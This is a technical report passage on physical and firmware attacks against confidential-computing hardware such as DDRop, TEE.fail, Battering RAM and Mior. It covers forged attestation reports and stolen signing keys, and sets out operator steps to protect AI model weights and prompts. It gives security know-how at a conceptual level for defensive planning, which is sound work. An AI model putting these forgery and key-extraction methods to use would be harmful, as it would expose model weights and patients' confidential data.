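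Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check for two applications that had no TEE protection, one of them a front end for a language model. Putting a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's report would not have stopped them, because they could write any hash into the forged CPU report.

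An interposer can also steal keys from the programs that customers run, so protecting Intel's signing enclaves alone would not be enough. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, kept a master key inside SGX on every machine that validated its transactions. The team extracted one machine's private key from the platform's own SGX program and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Similarly, if an AI operator gives every server the same key for its weights, tapping one server is enough to expose that key.

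### DDRop and Intel's stronger mode

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of freshness protection. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write and hides the resulting error from the processor, which continues as if the write had succeeded. Parts cost $159 per interposer in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. An attacker can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack needs only software.

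The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first interposer attack to interfere with DDR5 traffic rather than only observe it. Battering RAM's method doesn't work on DDR5 because the newer memory sends addresses differently.

On TDX, the attack starts with a page table, a list that determines which physical memory a CVM can use. The TDX module, Intel's trusted software, keeps these tables encrypted so that the host can't change them. When the host supplies memory for a new table, the module fills it with empty entries, but DDRop discards these writes. The memory still contains ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier, and the processor decrypts it into entries of the attacker's choice. This step, which worked every time, lets the attacker's CVM reach any address in the server's memory.

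The researchers used this access in two demonstrations.

In one attack, researchers started a rogue CVM and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the rogue CVM requested a report, the TDX module supplied one with the false measurement. Intel's normal signing process would accept that report as genuine, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. The run-time registers don't help the verifier, because a CVM that is malicious from the start can submit whatever measurements the approved software would have produced.

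In the other, they overwrote the setting that controls debug mode for a victim's CVM. As in the software attacks on AMD's context pages, each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debug mode on, and the researchers restored the original ciphertext after copying the victim's memory.

Intel's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, stops the attack on the victim's CVM but not the forged measurement. In this mode, the processor stores a 28-bit check value with every 64 bytes of memory. It computes the value from the ciphertext, the address and secret keys, and checks it whenever it reads the data. The default mode, logical integrity, doesn't store a check value.

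The check value depends on which CVM's key the processor used. If the attacker's CVM writes to the victim's memory, the processor computes the value with the attacker's key. When it later reads the data with the victim's key, the value doesn't match, and the processor reports an error.

The processor encrypts the record containing the rogue CVM's measurement with the rogue CVM's own key. The attacker writes to this record with that key, so the check value is correct. The check doesn't detect the discarded writes either, because the old ciphertext still matches its old check value. To detect the replay, the processor would need to calculate the check value using something that changes with every write. Intel's technical paper lists no protection against physical replay in either mode.

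The team also used DDRop to interfere with CVMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but reports forged attestation only for TDX.

| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment cost | Access besides control of the host | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | $10 | The memory module's information chip; no visit needed on some servers | Forged reports on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Interposer | Data read and changed in SGX; forged reports on SEV-SNP |
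| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Interposer | Signing key stolen from SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer | Signing key for SGX and TDX reports; other keys taken from an SEV-SNP CVM |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Interposer | Forged measurement and readable memory on TDX; interference with SEV-SNP |

### Should the hardware resist physical attacks?

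AMD fixed BadRAM but none of the interposer attacks from 2025. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. It had given the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM.

Intel takes a similar position. In a notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) declines to issue a CVE and cites a 2021 paper that had already described the limits of its server memory encryption. The notice also says that Fortanix, a security company, had reported a possible attack using an interposer capable of replays, which Intel likewise considers outside its protection. About a year later, DDRop demonstrated a replay attack of this general kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the newer research does not change its position.

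The researchers object that this excludes the party that users want protection from. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, summarise the sales pitch for TEEs as "lock out the cloud provider", but the cloud provider owns the building and employs the technicians. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. If the hardware can't withstand attacks by the company that runs it, users still have to trust that company.

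Chuang and colleagues say the dispute arises because vendors designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, while many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. The mismatch is greatest in blockchain networks that admit any machine that passes attestation, including one in an attacker's home.

The vendors published these limits in their technical documents, but the limits are hard to reconcile with promises that not even the cloud provider can see a customer's data. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use TEEs. The vendors' position is also narrower than the Confidential Computing Consortium's, which covers basic physical attacks.

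AMD's different treatment of BadRAM and Battering RAM corresponds to a practical difference between the attacks. Software alone can carry out BadRAM on some servers, and firmware can detect the false memory size at start-up. No software or firmware update can stop Battering RAM, as the researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek. When a vendor calls an attack out of scope, it is telling customers not to expect a fix, and their servers remain just as vulnerable.

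For the clinic, this means a CVM protects the letter from the cloud company's software and remote staff, but not reliably from a company willing to open the server's case.

### Who could install an interposer

De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors among the insiders who could install DDRop. A technician who only replaces parts would also need control of the host's software. If the cloud company gives no single employee both kinds of access, the technician needs an accomplice, either an administrator or an intruder who has already broken into the host. But the technician's part takes only minutes, and the accomplice can do the rest remotely.

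Someone could also plant an interposer or swap a memory module while the server is in transit or while workers are setting it up. The operator might then install a compromised machine even if the building is perfectly guarded. The attacker would have to break into the host later to use the device. Inspecting the hardware on arrival, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, gives the operator a chance to find the device before then.

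Governments can compel a cloud company to grant access. An order could cover both physical access and control of the host, so the government would not need to recruit an insider. Guards and inspections offer little protection, because the company that employs the guards would be carrying out the order. In its announcement of Battering RAM, KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance as a possible route and says that the attack leaves no trace.

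An attacker may not need access to the clinic's provider. They can use a stolen Intel key or a forged measurement from any suitable server, including one they bought, and a KMS that doesn't check which machine sent the request would release the key that decrypts the weights.

None of the five attacks reads the GPU's memory, but the weights and prompts are exposed in the CVM's memory before they reach the GPU.

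### Guarded sites and tamper detection

A guarded data centre helps only if the client or the KMS can tell that a report comes from inside it. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors on a list of machines in secure places, or requiring some proof of location. Several blockchain services were already introducing such checks when they wrote. Intel suggests that platform owners use the certificates that appear during attestation to identify the machines they control.

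Such a list doesn't help if an attacker taps a listed machine, because they could use a key stolen from it to produce reports that appear to come from an approved site. It also doesn't protect against the company that runs the site.

Tamper detection could reveal a visit that guards missed. The interposers that only observed DDR5 traffic had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment, so an operator could look for servers running below their normal memory speed. DDRop runs at full speed, so this check would miss it. A sealed case with a switch that erases keys when someone opens it would be harder to bypass, but the operator would have to restore the keys after every legitimate repair. A company that controls the switch can also turn it off before opening the case.

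Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon in Versal Gen 2, a family of programmable chips. The announcement does not cover the EPYC processors that run CVMs. This protection makes it harder to attack the inside of a chip, whereas the interposers in these attacks work outside the processor, on its connection to memory.

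### What better memory encryption would cost

Operators can turn on Intel's cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel recommends it against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. The mode stores its check values in space that memory normally uses to correct errors, so it needs no extra memory or transfers. But the server can then correct fewer memory errors, which matters to an operator with thousands of machines. The mode doesn't stop DDRop's forged measurement, and it doesn't stop TEE.fail because repeated data still produces repeated ciphertext.

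Programmers can add variation themselves by combining each secret with a new random value every time they store it. Intel warns that a random value that never changes only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. A value that changes with every write works better but uses more memory. This is practical for a 32-byte key, but it would add far more overhead for a whole serving program and 140 GB of weights.

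Restoring freshness in hardware is harder. The processor has to keep a counter for each piece of memory and increase it with every write, so that old data no longer matches. The attacker could replay an old counter along with the old data, so the processor has to protect the counters with more counters, up to a single value that it keeps on the chip.

The overhead grows with the size of the memory. In a simple design, each 64-byte line of memory has an 8-byte counter, and eight counters fit in one line. The lowest level of counters alone is one eighth the size of the protected memory, or 128 GB for 1 TB. Reaching a single line at the top takes 8 levels for 512 MB and 12 for 1 TB. The processor can keep frequently used counters on the chip, but other reads need extra trips to memory, which slow programs down.

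*SecDDR (2022)* proposes a lower-overhead way to protect the connection between the processor and the memory module. Both ends would have to support it, so operators would probably need new memory modules as well as new processors.

Existing servers can't get either improvement through an update. Intel told the TEE.fail team that microcode can't change the encryption in current processors, and the team expects interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

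## What must an operator do when a trusted platform is broken?

Suppose the company that serves the clinic's model learns that hosts can forge attestation reports on the processors it uses. Even if the company installs the manufacturer's fix on every server it owns, it can still lose the weights, because the KMS and the clinic's client use attestation reports to decide which machines to trust. Both also have to start rejecting reports from machines without the fix.

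### From a patch to a refused report

Recovery starts when the manufacturer writes new firmware or microcode with a higher security version number, a counter that goes up when an update closes a security hole. The updated processor derives a new signing key from that number, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key. Verifiers then raise the lowest version they accept.

AMD's VCEK shows how a key can depend on a version. As *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes it, the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the microcode on Zen 3 processors each have a number from 0 to 255. At each layer, the chip starts from a secret value and hashes it repeatedly:

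seed for version v = the secret, hashed 255 − v times

The seed for version 29 takes 226 hashes to compute, and the seed for version 28 takes 227. An attacker who breaks version 28 would have to reverse a hash to get the version 29 seed, which nobody knows how to do. An updated machine can easily compute an older seed by hashing its own, and AMD uses this to let it report an older version. Before SEV-SNP, AMD gave each chip one fixed key. An attacker could install old firmware, extract the key and sign reports for any version, and no update could repair that.

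The new key doesn't cancel the old one, so a report signed by the old firmware is still genuine, and a hostile host chooses which firmware to run. In the same study, researchers reinstalled an early firmware release on a Zen 3 server and ran their own code on the security processor, using a flaw that AMD had addressed in 2021. AMD can't remove this flaw from existing chips because it is in their permanent start-up code. It instead raised the version number, so the broken firmware could sign only as the old version. Verifiers that refused the old version were safe from this first attack, but one that accepted it could have released the weights to the attacker.

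The researchers then used their access to extract the chip's root secret. Anyone who has this secret can sign attestation reports for any firmware version, even one AMD has not yet released, so a verifier has to reject the chip whatever firmware version it reports.

The last step is raising the minimum version, and an operator has to time it carefully. Any of its servers that haven't been updated by then can't get the key to reload their models, but if the operator waits for the slowest server, attackers can use the old version until then.

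### Finding the fix in a report

Different fixes appear in different fields of a report, and some don't appear at all.

| Flaw | Fix | What a verifier should require |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode signature flaw, CVE-2024-56161 (Zen 3) | Microcode and SEV firmware from AMD | SNP version 24 |
| BadRAM (Zen 4) | Platform firmware from August 2024 and SEV firmware from October 2024, both from AMD | Patch level 22, with both updates installed |
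| Fabricked | Platform firmware from AMD, November and December 2025 | SNP version 29 and a mitigation bit on Zen 3, 28 on Zen 4, 5 on Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST (Zen 5) | Platform firmware from AMD, November 2025 | TEE version 2 |
| Staleus | Platform firmware from AMD, November and December 2025 | No value listed |
| TEE.fail | None planned by AMD | No version is safe |
| Battering RAM | None planned by AMD | No version is safe |

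On Zen 5, one firmware package fixes Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus, but a host can load new SEV firmware on a running server without replacing the rest of the package. A verifier that sees the version number for the Fabricked fix therefore can't be certain that the Staleus fix is present too.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a fix that appears as a single bit in the attestation report's platform information. On Zen 3, the fix didn't change the boot loader's version number. The bit is weaker evidence than a version number because the signing key doesn't depend on it. An attacker who could run code in the unfixed firmware might set the bit. AMD says the attack needs physical access and lies outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

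Operators also can't install the fixes until after the dates in AMD's bulletins. For StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* offers microcode or platform firmware. The date it gives for the platform firmware is when AMD released it to server makers, who then turn it into BIOS updates. In *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), the server seller Thomas-Krenn refers customers to the manufacturers Asus and Supermicro if they can't wait for its tested versions.

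Customers may also need to act. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers with virtual machines on Zen 5 had to patch the operating system, then stop the machines and start them again. Installing every fix may still not be enough, since *SKYFALL* exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier attacks.

### Mior's timetable

Mior lets a hostile host forge measurements on AMD servers, and it shows what a verifier can learn while a fix is pending.

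Before 12 August 2026, no fix existed. A vulnerable server could have the newest available firmware, so a verifier couldn't tell it apart from a safe one. A list of approved chips would have blocked only the attackers' own machines.

The Hacker News reports that AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, three months before the researchers published the attack. During those months, a verifier could have refused servers without the new firmware if AMD had raised the firmware's version number. An operator that raises its minimum version only after hearing of an attack would have kept accepting the old firmware. A fixed rule works better, such as refusing any version 30 days after its replacement comes out.

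The researchers published their paper in November, and XCA links to the source code, so other people could repeat the attack. AMD still planned to give server makers platform firmware in December. An operator had more reason to trust a server if its attestation report showed the August firmware, but the report couldn't show that the repair was complete.

At this stage, an operator should release keys for valuable weights only to listed servers that run the August firmware and whose BIOS the operator controls. Mior needs an altered BIOS, and the cloud provider usually controls the BIOS on a rented server. The operator should apply the same rule to Zen 3 and Zen 4, which the researchers consider potentially affected. The operator could keep answering the clinic's requests, but should tell the clinic that attestation doesn't currently rule out an attack by the cloud provider.

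As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that AMD had released the platform firmware or named a minimum version for Mior. Once both are available, the operator has to wait for its server maker's BIOS update, restart its machines, and then refuse every attestation report with a version below the new minimum.

The Fabricked fixes came out in a safer order. AMD gave server makers the last of the fixes for its main server firmware in December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026, so operators had about four months to install them before the flaw became public.

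### Retired software that still passes attestation

An attacker can also get in through old software on a fully patched processor. In an attack called "bring your own vulnerable enclave", the attacker starts an approved program with a known flaw and then exploits the flaw.

Suppose version 7 of the loader that decrypts the weights has a bug that lets the host run code inside the TEE. The operator moves all its servers to version 8 but leaves version 7 in the KMS policy in case it needs to roll back. An intruder who kept a copy of version 7 starts it on a compromised host. The attestation report is accurate and version 7's measurement is still on the approved list, so the KMS releases the data key to the loader, and the intruder uses the bug to take it.

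The operator must remove version 7 from the key-release policy and from the list that clients use, and shut down any copy still running, because that copy already has the key. If the KMS accepts any image with the operator's signature, the policy has no entry for version 7 to remove, so each signed image needs a version number and the KMS must reject images below a minimum version.

A KMS that lists the measurement of an image built with a flawed library will go on accepting that image after the maintainers withdraw the library's source code, because the measurement doesn't change. Sardar and colleagues list several flawed attestation libraries that their maintainers archived between July and September 2026.

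### Steps after a suspected break

Several of these attacks restore what they changed or leave no trace, so an operator rarely gets proof of a break and has to act on suspicion.

1. The operator stops key release, most simply by disconnecting the KMS. Servers that have already loaded the model can keep running. This comes first because an attacker with a forged report could otherwise collect any new key as soon as the operator created it. If prompts are at risk, the operator also tells clients to reject the affected machines.

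2. It identifies the affected machines. The KMS log should show which chip received which key, when, and with what firmware. An unknown chip is a warning, as is one chip that appears in two places. A thief who has stolen one chip's key can put any measurement in a report, but can't make the report appear to come from another chip. Technicians should look for interposers, and they can also reinstall genuine firmware on suspect Zen 3 servers. Both software methods in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* permanently alter the chip, so a chip attacked in either way should then fail to start or sign with a key that AMD never certified. A chip that passes this test could still have lost its root secret to a physical attack.

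3. It rotates the keys, which means replacing them and disabling the old ones. These include the KMS wrapping key, the data keys, and any passwords or connection keys that were in the CVM's memory. Before releasing the new keys, the operator installs the available fixes and raises the minimum version.

4. It encrypts the weights again under a new data key. Wrapping the old data key with a new KMS key is much faster but doesn't help if the attacker already has the data key. The operator should also delete files encrypted with the old key, including backups.

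5. It replaces machines whose signing keys may be stolen. If an AMD attacker got only the key for one firmware version, an update and a higher minimum are enough. If the attacker got the root secret, the operator has to retire the processor, take it off every approved list and ask the manufacturer to revoke its certificates. Other companies need to know too, because a verifier elsewhere might still trust that chip.

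6. It tells users which machines were affected, over what period, and what an attacker could have read. The clinic may have its own duty to inform patients, so a first notice shouldn't wait until the operator has replaced every server.

The operator can repair its machines, policies and filters, but if someone has copied the model weights, it can't undo that. New encryption protects the operator's files and future models but doesn't stop the thief from using the copied weights.

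The operator also cannot make prompts secret again once an attacker has read them. If a server uses one key pair from start-up until shutdown, an attacker who steals the private key can decrypt every recorded prompt that clients encrypted with the public key, including those recorded before the theft. Changing keys often limits the damage, provided the server deletes the old private keys.

Attestation reports made while the platform was broken lose their value as evidence, including any that a regulator relied on. Even after the repair, nobody can tell from the reports alone which were true.

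### Ways to avoid depending on one vendor

Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the private key behind attestation has not leaked. A provider can't guarantee this for a chip someone else designed, so an operator may want a second barrier.

The operator can require reports from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does on Google Cloud. One might be the processor and the other a separate security chip that measures the BIOS. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would then also need a valid report from the security chip. Both reports must come from the same machine, or the attacker could forward the security chip's report from another one, as TEE.fail did with a GPU's report.

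The operator can also split the data key between two KMSs. For the key 1011, one KMS could hold a random share, such as 0110, and the other would hold 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. But the TEE has to combine them to decrypt the weights, so an attacker who can read its memory gets the whole key. If both KMSs rely on the same processor's report, an attacker can use one forged report to get both shares.

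Mixing hardware, with some servers on Intel and others on AMD, makes theft easier because both hold the same weights and a thief needs to break only one. The advantage is that when one vendor's platform is broken, the operator can drop that vendor from the KMS policy and continue on the other. But the other vendor may have vulnerabilities too. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of these vulnerabilities had no fix yet.

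The table below is inferred from how each attack works, not from tests.

| Attack | Two roots of trust | Split key | Mixed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel signing key stolen with TEE.fail, or an AMD root secret | Stopped if both reports must come from one machine | Stopped only if each KMS checks a different root | Not stopped; the operator can switch vendors, but TEE.fail also takes other keys from AMD CVMs |
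| Fabricked and Mior | Stopped if the second root measures the BIOS | Stopped only if one KMS checks the BIOS measurement | Not stopped; the operator can switch to Intel |
| BreakFAST, Staleus or Skyfall on an approved server | Not stopped if the intruder takes over the hypervisor after start-up | Not stopped | Not stopped; the operator can switch to Intel |
| DDRop on an approved server | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped; The Hacker News lists both vendors as affected |
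| Stolen KMS administrator account | Not stopped | Stopped if the account controls only one KMS | Not stopped |
| Retired image with a known flaw | Not stopped | Stopped if either KMS has removed the image | Not stopped |
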